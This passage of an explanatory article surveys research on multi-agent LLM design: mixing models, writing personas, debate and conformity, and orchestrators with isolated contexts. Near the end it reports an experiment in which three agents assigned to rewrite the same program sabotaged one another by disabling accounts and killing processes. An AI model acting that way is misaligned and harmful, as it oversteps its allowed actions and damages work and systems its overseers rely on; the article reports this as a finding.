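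Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, did make that comparison. Three agents playing a farmer, a conservationist and a community representative discussed land use for ten rounds. In one version all three ran on Qwen3. In the others they ran on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, with the models rotated between the roles. These are averages over the three prompt formats the researchers tried, with each measure running from 0 to 1:

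| Team | Rebuts the last speaker | Avoids repeating itself | Resembles its persona text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Qwen3 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Mixed, Qwen3 as farmer | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Mixed, Llama 3 as farmer | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Mixed, Mistral as farmer | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

The all-Qwen3 team repeated itself more than any of the three mixed teams. It rebutted less than two of them but more than the third, so the effect on rebuttal depends on which model had which role. Resemblance to the persona barely differed between teams.

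Bo and colleagues credit the variety of models, but Qwen3 may just be more repetitive than the other two. Running all-Llama 3 and all-Mistral teams would have tested that. The repetition score compares each agent's message with its own previous one, so it doesn't measure whether the farmer sounded different from the conservationist.

Changing the prompt reduced repetition about as much as mixing models did. The new prompt format made each agent sort the earlier arguments into groups before replying. This raised the score for avoiding repetition from 0.43 to 0.62 in the main mixed team. In the all-Qwen3 team, it raised the score from 0.25 to 0.38, close to what the mixed teams scored without it. For a designer who already has a working model, changing the prompt is the better first step because it takes less work than adding other models.

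### Strong models that copy weak ones

The stronger model in a pair won't necessarily determine the style of the conversation. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents solve mazes, with each agent seeing only about half the squares. The agents had to agree on every move but received no instructions on how to describe the map.

When OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation, it set out a coordinate system, described its map and asked for the missing squares. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini opened with a loose description, o3 partly copied that format and planned only the next few steps. GPT-4.1 mini also adopted o3's conventions. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means the agents reached the goal.

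Davidson and colleagues show the imitation in sample transcripts but don't count how often it happens, so copying may explain only part of the difference in scores. A designer can still easily take advantage of the imitation by letting the agent with the better format speak first. In the same study, a single opening message from o3 considerably improved the work of two weaker agents, while bringing o3 in later helped less.

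These agents had the same job, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether mixing models protects a role. However, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower in same-model pairs than in mixed ones. If half of the mixed conversations contained a disagreement, about 38% of the same-model ones would. A verifier running on the planner's model might therefore object less often. But some of the extra disagreements in mixed pairs could be confusion, such as one agent reading coordinates as row then column and the other as column then row.

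### Choosing the models

Giving two agents different models starts them with different voices, and those differences can partly survive a long conversation. It does much less to keep their roles distinct, because each agent still has its own model's weaknesses. A buyer agent whose model is prone to acting as an assistant will still tend to do so, whichever model runs the hotel agent. Maliha and colleagues even found lower role consistency in mixed-model teams when nothing checked the agents' messages.

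A designer should therefore test each model in the role it will play, and replace the one that slips out of its role, before looking for a contrasting partner. This takes some work, because a model can behave differently with each partner and in each role. Five candidate models for two roles make 25 pairings, so testing each pairing 100 times takes 2,500 conversations.

Mixing models can also reduce performance. In the maze study, a mixed pair generally scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy than with each other. There are other reasons to mix models despite this. For example, mixed models sometimes give more accurate answers in debates.

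The main drawback for voice is that the designer gets whatever styles the models' developers trained. Running the buyer on Grok and the hotel on Claude may make them easy to tell apart, but it won't make the buyer blunt and the hotel warm unless the designer specifies those styles in their prompts.

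## Varied personas: writing a different character for each agent

A designer can specify an agent's manner by writing it a persona. For the invented buyer and hotel agents, two contrasting personas might read:

> You are Ray, a retired freight broker who books rooms for travelling engineers. You write in short, plain sentences. You think hotels use extras to hide a high price.

> You are Elena, and you run the front desk of a family hotel on the harbour. You write warmly and describe each room in detail. You would rather give a guest breakfast than cut the rate.

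In each persona, the second sentence should affect the agent's voice and the third its judgement. If the hotel agent offers a room at $180 with breakfast, a buyer agent that has taken on Ray's opinions would ask for the price without breakfast. One that has taken on only his manner might reply, "Fine. Book it," which sounds like Ray but doesn't reflect his opinions.

Both agents would still need role instructions, since Ray's persona doesn't state the client's limit. The characters could also grow alike once the agents start talking to each other, even if they are distinct when each agent writes alone. Much of the research on varied personas tests agents that answer alone and measures their opinions more often than their voices.

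### From a job title to a biography

Yao tested how much a persona needs to contain. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions, such as what is wrong with capitalism, as 20 different people. Each person had four descriptions of increasing length. Yao reduced the answers to bare opinions and measured the average cosine distance between their embeddings. These are simple averages over the seven models, with one of the 20 people as the example:

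| Description | What the prompt contained | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | A helpful assistant | 0.599 |
| Job | An elementary school teacher | 0.659 |
| Basic | Adds Sarah Johnson, 34, a Black woman in Atlanta | 0.652 |
| Profile | Adds education, income, family, religion and politics | 0.655 |
| Biography | Adds about 150 words on her life and views | 0.672 |

The job alone produced about 82% of the gain from the full biography. Adding a name, age, gender, race and city reduced the distance in five of the seven models, though only slightly in two of them. Yao suggests that a job title calls up a wide range of associations, while demographic details push a model towards stereotypes. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

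Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect, and the same was true of raising its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random. Lines describing a personality, such as "You are direct, pragmatic, and focused on efficiency", had a little over a third of the effect of a job. A designer might use such a line to make the buyer blunt, but it may change an agent's tone more than its ideas. However, Yao used only five of these lines, compared with 20 jobs, so the lines offered less variety.

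A short persona therefore seems enough to vary agents' opinions. It may not be enough to vary their voices, which Yao's measure did not cover. In the Berlin reminder experiment, repeating the whole persona maintained a character's behaviour better than a two-sentence reminder did.

### Different labels, similar judgements

Xiao and colleagues gave their 1,144 characters far more detail, with 26 attributes each, including age, politics, hobbies and medical history. The characters answered alone and never met. The researchers compared their answers to the personality questionnaire with those of 2,058 Americans. Around each American's answers they marked out a neighbourhood, just large enough to take in a set number of the most similar other Americans, and then calculated:

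coverage = neighbourhoods containing at least one character / all neighbourhoods

The best model covered 80% of the neighbourhoods and the worst 6%. Adding more characters barely helped, because their answers were mostly like those of the existing characters.

The characters also judged 131 moral dilemmas, deciding whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. In every model, a character's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in these judgements. The characters' identities seem to have shaped their introductions more than their judgements, since 57% of the introductions mentioned the character's politics, 86% their country and 89% their gender.

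The test's design may partly explain that. Each character had instructions to judge as an "impartial, third-person observer", which is close to telling it to leave its politics aside. The dilemmas also had no human comparison, and real liberals and conservatives might largely agree on who was rude at a wedding.

Training models to play characters did not make the population more varied on the personality questionnaire. Llama 3.1 8B covered 47% of the human neighbourhoods, but a version trained on literary characters covered 16%. Qwen3-32B fell from 64% to 56% after similar training, and a related model with further reinforcement learning covered 38%. One likely reason is that this training teaches a model to imitate one character at a time and does not reward it for keeping a thousand characters different from each other.

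The trained Llama model may also have become worse at questionnaires. It chose the middle answer 84% of the time, and its characters matched their assigned traits less closely than before. On the moral dilemmas, the trained model used the equivalent of 4.3 of the five options, compared with 3.0 for the original. But a model choosing at random would use nearly all five, so a wide spread isn't evidence that the characters have distinct moral views.

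### Whether a character lasts

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of personas in conversation. Two agents running on the same model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and their ideal dinner guest. The themes came from a psychology experiment on how people become close. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, the agents filled in 14 questionnaires with 40 scales in total. Choi and colleagues counted a scale as stable if they found no statistically significant change.

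The first test used nine models without personas. The three smallest open models were stable on 20 to 27 of the 40 scales, compared with five for GPT-4o and seven for Llama 3.1 405B. The larger models invented personal histories as they talked, which may have shaped their later answers. The small models often replied that they were only an AI, so their stability doesn't show that they played a character well.

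The researchers then gave personas to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Some were outgoing and goal-oriented, and the researchers expected these to resist a partner's influence. Others were sensitive and empathetic. The table shows how many of the 40 scales stayed stable:

| Model | No persona | Outgoing personas | Sensitive personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 16 | 10 |

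Choi and colleagues conclude that assigning a persona doesn't guarantee a stable identity. Even Llama's improvement is doubtful, because the researchers ran 20 conversations per model without personas but only ten for each type of persona. A smaller sample makes any change harder to detect, and they counted undetected changes as stability, so the personas would have looked somewhat better even if they had no effect.

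Both models are now old, and the experiment can't show whether two contrasting characters stay distinct, because the researchers deliberately paired similar ones. *LLM Agents in Interaction* provides better evidence on that: the writing of its creative and analytical agents became much harder to tell apart once they had worked together.

### Reading each other's answers

Yao also put personas into group discussions, where five agents answered a question over three rounds and could read each other's answers. Compared with no persona, full biographies raised the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when agents answered alone, but by only 15% in the discussions.

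Yao takes this as a sign that agents converge when they can see each other's answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because 20 personas answered alone and only five took part in each discussion. The average distance between opinions also doesn't show convergence. Biographies increased it by about the same amount in both settings (13.6% alone and 11.9% in discussion), and in all seven models, agents with biographies had opinions further apart in discussion than alone. Discussion may have reduced the number of separate positions without bringing the remaining ones closer together.

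Asking the agents to disagree did not push their opinions further apart than a neutral prompt did, although asking them to agree brought their opinions closer.

Discussion changed how the agents wrote. About 40% of messages in the discussions contained phrases acknowledging another speaker, compared with 1.5% of the answers agents wrote alone. Yao removed such phrases before measuring variety, so five agents could have adopted the same courteous manner without affecting the results.

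A designer could test this by giving the buyer agent the same series of hotel offers twice, first with the persona of Ray and then with that of someone who loves extras. If only the wording of its replies differs, the personas have changed its voice but not its judgement. Repeating the test after a long negotiation would show whether any difference in voice or judgement had lasted.

### Experts, students and leaders

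A group's structure can also limit its variety, whatever its members' personas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three agents that came up with ideas for AI research. The agents, which all ran on DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiments, discussed a topic for four rounds, and then one of them wrote a research proposal. The researchers ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for each kind of group, which should have given 1,000 proposals per kind.

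They measured the variety of the proposals with the Vendi score, the effective number of different texts in a collection. When experts judged which of two collections was more varied, they agreed with the score 87% of the time. The score compares proposals from separate groups, so it doesn't measure whether agents within a group differed from each other.

| Group | Members | Vendi score, all topics together |
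|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | First-year PhD students | 8.08 |
| Leader-led | A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 |
| Vertical | Senior, mid-career and early-career researchers | 6.08 |
| Naive | Senior researchers with no separate roles | 5.57 |
| Interdisciplinary | An AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher | 4.65 |

The interdisciplinary groups, whose members differed most in expertise, produced the least varied proposals. Chen and colleagues attribute this to deference among experts, but the prompts gave none of the three experts authority over the others. A simpler explanation is that every interdisciplinary group had the same three specialities, and the agent writing the proposal had to use points from all of them. The variety within each group therefore probably made the groups more alike, and their proposal titles often repeated words such as "multi-scale", "clinical"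 and "biological".

To isolate the effect of a leader, the researchers compared leader-led groups with leaderless groups of senior researchers, scoring each topic separately. The leaderless groups scored 3.09 to 3.45 across three temperature settings, while the leader-led groups scored 2.29 to 2.79. Even without a leader, 50 proposals on one topic contained only a little over three proposals' worth of variety. Whether a group had a leader explained 42% of the variation in scores, and temperature explained 14%.

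In another experiment, no group had a leader, and the researchers varied only the agents' seniority and the tone of their instructions, which was either directive ("focus on X") or exploratory ("what aspects interest you?"). Seniority, tone and their combination explained 9.2% of the variation. Percentages from separate experiments aren't directly comparable, but the raw differences also suggest that having a leader had a larger effect. It lowered the score by about 0.69 on average, while seniority changed it by 0.14 and tone by 0.08.

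In these flat groups, the senior researchers were slightly more varied than the junior ones (3.02 compared with 2.89). Telling an agent that it is an expert therefore doesn't seem to narrow its ideas. Chen and colleagues conclude that senior personas reduce variety only when they are part of a hierarchy.

The study's results on leaders are not entirely consistent. When the researchers scored all topics together, as in the table, leader-led groups scored higher than the leaderless senior ones. That score also rises with differences between topics, so its ranking needn't match the per-topic one. More worryingly, one appendix implies that the leaderless groups scored 1.66 per topic at the default temperature instead of 3.09, which would reverse the per-topic result. This is probably a labelling mistake, since the mean and spread match those reported elsewhere in the study for GPT-5.1. The leaderless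 groups also scored higher in the separate runs at the other two temperatures.

The transcripts suggest that a leader narrows the discussion by setting directions that collaborators rarely challenge. In one session on neuroscience, the leader assigned one collaborator to applications of brain imaging and the other to its limits and ethics. Neither suggested another direction, and the final title combined the leader's opening themes. A collaborator began a message with a deferential phrase such as "Building on" in 61% of leader-led sessions, and with an objection in fewer than 1%.

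But the variety was lost because the collaborators were following their prompt, which told them to follow the leader's assignments. A designer who wants collaborators to offer competing ideas has to make that part of their role.

Changing who reads whose ideas had less consistent effects. Chen and colleagues recommend a blind first round, in which agents write down their ideas before reading anyone else's. With GPT-5.1, this format scored 2.53, compared with 1.66 for an ordinary discussion, but a format in which every agent saw the full history scored 2.82. With senior personas on DeepSeek-V3, the full-history format scored higher than the blind format on all 20 topics, while with student personas the two scored about the same. The blind format also brought in a leader near the end, which might have reduced its benefit.

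The researchers also replaced two of the three copies of DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In a small test on five topics, this raised the interdisciplinary groups' score from 2.20 to 2.94 but did not raise the student groups' score. In a larger test on all 20 topics, the student groups' score rose too, from 2.75 to 3.40. Three different models playing much the same student produced more varied proposals than one model playing an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher.

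## Debate experiments: whether distinct roles lead to better joint answers

A team of agents can keep its varied proposals when the goal is many ideas, but it has to settle its differences when it needs one right answer. Agents can correct each other only if they sometimes change their answers, but if they readily adopt each other's answers, they stop being separate checks.

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and the team goes with the majority. If their errors are independent:

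all three right = 0.7³ = 34.3%

exactly two right = 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%

majority right = 34.3% + 44.1% = 78.4%

If all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the extra agents add nothing.

Discussing the question first could raise or lower the 78.4%. Exactly one agent is right on 18.9% of questions and might persuade the other two, but exactly two are right on 44.1%, and the third might persuade them to change their answers. Because the second case is 7/3 times as common, a lone right agent must be 7/3 times as likely to change the majority's answer as a lone wrong agent for discussion to match a vote.

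### ChatEval's referees

In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether distinct personas improve agents' joint verdicts. The agents compared two chatbots' answers to each of 80 questions, and the researchers checked the verdicts against people's. A single ChatGPT agent matched people on 53.8% of the questions, as did two agents with the same role prompt. Two agents with different personas matched people on 60.0%.

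That is a difference of five questions, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also set the temperature to 0, so two agents with identical prompts were unlikely to disagree. Teams of three or four personas reached 62.5%, but adding a fifth lowered the score, and longer discussions didn't help.

In a sample discussion, one agent preferred the more detailed answer, another praised the shorter one, and a third called them equal. All three eventually called it a tie, as human judges had. But agents that tended to compromise would have reached the same verdict.

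### Voting without discussion

Debates often end in a vote, so a gain over a single agent may come from the vote rather than the debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested voting with and without debate, using five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B on seven benchmarks. A single agent averaged 72.1%, and a vote on five independent answers averaged 76.9%. When the agents read each other's answers and revised their own before voting, the average was 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five.

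They explain this with a model in which an agent keeps a tally of support for each answer. Suppose an agent's tally is 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, and its peer is right 70% of the time. Adding the peer's answer moves the agent's belief in the right answer from 0.7 to 8/11 or 7/11, but on average it stays the same:

0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

In this model, debate does not improve an agent's answers on average, because the model assumes that agents only count answers, without weighing the arguments for them. Debate could help if right answers came with more convincing arguments.

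The agents in the study also had distinct personas. The mathematics team had an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer, and the medical team included a doctor and a psychologist.

| Questions | Agents | Vote on first answers | After two rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Identical | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mathematics | Distinct personas | 93.7% | 80.3% | 74.3% |
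| Medicine | Identical | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Medicine | Distinct personas | 82.4% | 84.2% | 83.8% |

In mathematics, personas lowered the agents' average accuracy from 87.1% to 80.5% but barely affected the accuracy of their vote. This may be because the agents' errors overlapped less, or because one weak persona pulled down the average. Debate then reduced accuracy more for the team with varied personas than for the team of identical agents.

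In medicine, personas helped with and without debate. The scores are consistent with a set of 272 questions, which would mean the varied team answered eight more questions correctly in the first vote and gained another five from two rounds of debate. That small further gain is the study's best sign that relevant expertise can make discussion worthwhile.

Using different models could also make agents' errors less similar. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues let agents switch at random between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. The debate method that did best with mixed models averaged 76.7% across nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% using GPT-4o-mini alone and 69.9% using Llama alone.

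The researchers recommend mixing models because of gains like these. However, a single GPT-4o-mini agent told to think step by step averaged 77.0% across the same benchmarks (calculated from their published scores). The mixed debate offered no improvement for a designer who already has the stronger model.

### Convergence and conformity

An agent that adopts a peer's answer may have found a good reason to (justified convergence), may only be following the group (conformity), or may have been unsure to begin with. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, separated some of these cases. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions independently. For 1,040 questions on which they disagreed, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: thinking alone, seeing its peers' answers, and seeing their reasoning too.

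Thinking alone changed 37% of the answers, so without this control, peers would have appeared to cause many changes that they didn't. Of the 3,277 answers that thinking alone left unchanged, agents switched 960 to a peer's answer after seeing their peers' choices. Of these switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

Even the 349 corrections may not be justified convergence, because an agent can follow a majority that happens to be right. When the researchers constructed the peers' answers, an agent was right 14.0% of the time if one of its four peers was right, and 89.2% of the time if three were.

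Showing agents a peer's argument as well as its answer doesn't necessarily protect them from adopting a wrong answer. In cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible, it adopted one peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no explanation, and 87.0% of the time when the peer added a plausible but wrong one. DeepSeek and Qwen models resisted better, but the explanation made them more likely to adopt the wrong answer too.

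Reading the peers' reasoning improved individual accuracy on the disputed questions, from 42.2% after thinking alone to 45.9%. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time either way. Debate corrected 107 group answers and turned another 107 from right to wrong, while using 57% more tokens than thinking alone.

An agent can also give in to the group without fully adopting its view. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is?" They examined the internal activations of agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority. In all four models, some of these agents still represented the country behind their original answer. Agents may therefore have converged less than their agreement suggests.

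Agents may also accommodate each other by trading answers, which leaves them no closer to agreement. In one of Zhang and colleagues' transcripts, three agents had to name the feeling of having fun. Two chose "pleasure" and one chose "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, leaving two for "laughter" and one for "pleasure".

### Roles that require disagreement

Hao and colleagues tried to prevent conformity by telling the agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer to resist doing so. These agents then made fewer new errors but also fewer corrections, with no detectable gain in accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to give this kind of instruction only to agents that had started with the right answer, accuracy rose by 14.6 points in the group most at risk. Designers can't do this in practice, because they use debate to find answers they don't already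 have.

A role can also make an agent disagree because its prompt says to, not because it has a reason. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) varied how strongly two debaters had to disagree while translating ambiguous Chinese sentences. In one debate, the first agent proposed "Eat up an enemy division", the second proposed "Eliminate an enemy division", and a judge agent chose the second version. Some pressure to disagree improved the translations, but requiring disagreement on every point did not give the best results.

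On 200 trick arithmetic questions, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, while a vote on several answers reached only 29.5%. The researchers chose questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong. Agents are likely to share such errors, which limits what voting can achieve. The choice of questions also favors an opponent who must reject the first answer.

Requiring agents to oppose each other can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues tested this method on nine standard benchmarks with four models, and it never significantly beat a single agent thinking step by step. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 51.9% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 71.7% when the model answered them directly.

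Milder personas had smaller effects. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight persona prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. They ran 45 combinations of them on a commonsense test, using two copies of Qwen3 32B. Accuracy ranged from 82.0%, with two peacemakers, to 83.9%. Without any persona, the pair scored 83.6%, and one agent working alone scored 85.5%.

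Yao and colleagues recommend combining independent and cooperative agents. Their results support avoiding two peacemakers more clearly than mixing the two types, because the best combination of Qwen and Llama used two troublemakers. Choosing the best of 45 or 81 combinations also favours some that scored well by chance.

Their "disagreement collapse rate" doesn't separate conformity from stubbornness. It covers questions on which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and it counts a failure unless all of them end up right. A failure can therefore mean that an agent abandoned the right answer or that its partner refused to accept it.

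Telling an agent to be hostile may change its voice more than its judgement. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had two or three agents, running on recent models such as GPT-5.6, discuss opinion questions. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement; with hostile ones, 10% to 19% did. But in over 90% of comparisons, an agent's last choice was the same as its first, so a heated transcript is weak evidence that any agent reconsidered. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the agents should have changed their minds.

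### Independent answers first, a vote or judge last

A team can keep the benefits of both independence and discussion by having each agent answer alone first. The program records these answers. When the answers differ, the agents criticise each other's work in distinct roles. One might check the calculations while another looks for a counterexample. A vote or a separate judge then decides, so no agent has to give way for the team to finish.

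Independent first answers are the best-supported technique, since a vote on them accounts for most of the gains attributed to debate. Disagreements among them also show which questions need discussion. Hao and colleagues' agents all agreed on 79% of questions, but the published accuracies imply that about one in seven of those unanimous answers was wrong. A debate triggered only by disagreement would miss these errors, though using different models for the first answers could expose some of them.

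The program should keep the first answers, because discussion can make agreement less informative. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) reports this for medical questions, where agreement can help decide which cases to defer. An agent's own first answer may also need to stay in its context. When Ni and Zou hid it, Qwen 3.5 4B switched to the majority's answer on 89% of questions, compared with 8% when it was visible. Keeping the first answer in context could also make the agent harder to correct.

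A judge at the end of a debate can help but isn't reliable. Adding one to Yao and colleagues' pair of Qwen agents raised accuracy from 83.6% to 86.7%. When one agent had started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one, the judge still chose wrongly 41% of the time, not much better than chance. In the translation study, a GPT-4 judge favoured the debater that also ran on GPT-4. The researchers call this bias, though GPT-4 was also the better translator.

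A judge with several answers to compare may also limit the damage from one bad agent. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with a deliberately faulty agent, systems with one agent above the others lost 5.5% of their performance, compared with 23.7% for systems that passed work from one agent to the next. But this comparison mainly shows the value of having two agents do the same job, because a faulty debater has a partner answering the same question, while MetaGPT's faulty engineer was the only agent writing the code.

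*HCP-MAD* (2026) combines several of these steps. Two agents answer separately, and the program stops if they agree. Otherwise they debate, and if they deadlock or swap answers, more agents join and the team votes.

Distinct roles during the criticism are the least tested part of the design. ChatEval's advantage was five questions, and the personas in *Debate or Vote* helped in medicine but made mathematics debates worse. A direct test would start every team from the same independent answers, end with the same voting method, and vary only the roles in between. It would also need to check that the agents kept to those roles, for example that a critic did not start defending the group's answer.

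## Orchestrators and separate contexts: limiting which agents talk to each other

Agents in a debate team may start from independent answers, but they still read each other's answers afterwards. Some designers remove that stage by having an orchestrator divide up the task. Each worker agent does its part without seeing the others' work, and only the results go back to the orchestrator. This should keep roles distinct, because a worker can't imitate messages it never reads, but it may also miss information it needs.

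### How Anthropic's research system divides a question

The best-documented example is the web research tool that the AI company Anthropic described in June 2025, in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A user might ask for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a stock index. A single agent searched slowly, one step after another, and failed to find the answer. The multi-agent system found it by splitting the question:

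| Step | Agent | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead agent | The user's question | A saved plan and a brief for each worker |
| 2 | Each worker | Its own brief and search results | Its findings |
| 3 | Lead agent | The question, the plan and the findings | More briefs, or a report |
| 4 | Citation agent | The report and the source documents | The report with citations |

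The lead agent saves its plan because the program cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then waits for the current group of workers to finish. Until they do, it can't steer them and they can't consult each other.

A worker gets little information about the job beyond its brief, so the brief largely serves as its role prompt. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. Early briefs, some as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", did not separate one worker's job from another's. As a result, one worker looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025.

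The multi-agent system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. This figure measures task success, and extra computation may explain much of the gain. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many as a chat. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a separate browsing test. Anthropic published no comparison at equal token use and no count of workers that left their roles.

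### What isolation does for role and voice

Suppose four workers each have a 200-word brief and write 2,000 words. In a shared conversation, each worker's context would eventually hold 8,000 words of messages, three-quarters of them written by other agents. With separate contexts, each worker would see only its own 2,000 words, and its brief would make up about 9% of the text instead of 2%, although long search results would shrink both percentages.

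The arrangement also suits the models' training as assistants, because a research worker stays in its role just by answering a request. The model playing the invented buyer had to act against that training.

Isolating agents can stop their voices from converging, but it doesn't make those voices different to begin with. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a writing workshop in which agents could choose any subject. Several of them, in more than one run, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their code branch the same name. Agents running on the same model therefore still need different personas to sound different. In the research system, the user wouldn't notice if the other agents sounded alike, because the lead agent writes the whole report.

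### Cognition's objection

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice the day before Anthropic's post appeared. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that divides the job of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes, between two workers. One misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., the other makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and a final agent has to combine the mismatched pieces.

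Yan argues that giving both workers the user's original request wouldn't be enough. In a real product, the orchestrator has probably talked to the user and examined the code, and any detail it picked up could change what the request means. Even workers that understand the task perfectly may choose clashing visual styles, because each makes small decisions that the other can't see. Yan therefore recommends sharing the full record of what every agent has done, or using only one agent. For very long tasks, a separate model can compress the history into key events and decisions, although Yan warns that this is hard to get right.

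This advice conflicts with isolating contexts to keep roles apart. A worker that reads the full record is less likely to contradict the other workers but has far more of their writing to imitate. Yan's example is about consistency, though, and neither worker in it leaves its role. The post has no measurements of either problem.

Some readers thought the two companies disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggested. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, pointed out that a model that compresses the history for another model is itself a second agent. In a short blog post, *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) wrote that Anthropic's detailed account had removed his long-standing doubts about multi-agent systems. Anthropic had also conceded much of Yan's point by describing most coding as a poor fit for its design because the parts of a coding task depend on each other too much.

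jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a "game of telephone", in which a message changes as people pass it on. Anthropic used the same phrase for this danger and proposed a partial remedy, in which a worker saves its report or code as a file and sends the lead agent only a reference to it. Later agents can then read the original instead of a summary.

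### What the companies have said since

By April 2026 Cognition was using several agents itself. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against letting many agents write code in parallel, but recommends designs in which one agent writes and the others advise or criticize.

One of these is a reviewer that checks Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. Cognition found that the reviewer works best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context. It has to work out what the code does without reading the instructions, so it may question the coder's assumptions. Its context is also much shorter than the coder's. Yan gives no results for a reviewer that shared the coder's context, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

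The coder then uses its knowledge of the user's wishes to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Yan warns that without this step, the agents can loop endlessly or do work nobody asked for.

Cognition does the reverse for an adviser. When a coding agent consults a stronger model about a difficult problem, it passes on a copy of its entire context. This seems sensible, because a reviewer needs independence from the coder's reasoning, but an adviser can't help much without knowing what the coder has tried.

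Devin can also manage other copies of Devin. Yan reports that the managers tended to give overly detailed orders about code they had little information on, and acted as if the agents under them had the same information they did. Workers didn't share useful discoveries with the other agents unless Cognition had specifically designed the system to make them do so.

Anthropic's post of August 2026 makes a similar distinction. Agents work together well when one can treat another like a tool, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no obvious hierarchy. In one experiment, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon began to sabotage each other, for example by disabling accounts and killing processes. All three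 were doing their assigned jobs, so better role-keeping would not have helped. An orchestrator that knew about all three assignments could have spotted the conflict before the agents started.

Naming an orchestrator in the prompt may not achieve much. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups got a general instruction to form teams, some got a list of specialised teams, and some had a chief executive agent to hand out the work. All three setups produced bad games. Older models kept proposing conflicting changes, while most newer ones avoided conflict by hardly touching each other's files. Anthropic measured how much code the agents merged and shared, but not whether they stayed in their assigned teams or obeyed the chief executive.

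### Central and decentralised teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison, with 260 combinations of model, team layout and type of task. In a central team, workers communicated only with an orchestrator. In a decentralised team, they debated with each other until they reached a consensus. These are the changes in success rate compared with a single agent:

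| Task | Central team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web browsing | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The type of task mattered far more than the layout. In the financial work, one agent could read company filings while another read the news, and the orchestrator combined what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making it. The central team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Across all six types of task, including command-line work, the success rate was 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for central teams and 47.7% for decentralised ones. Both kinds of team took more than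 three and a half times as many turns as a single agent.

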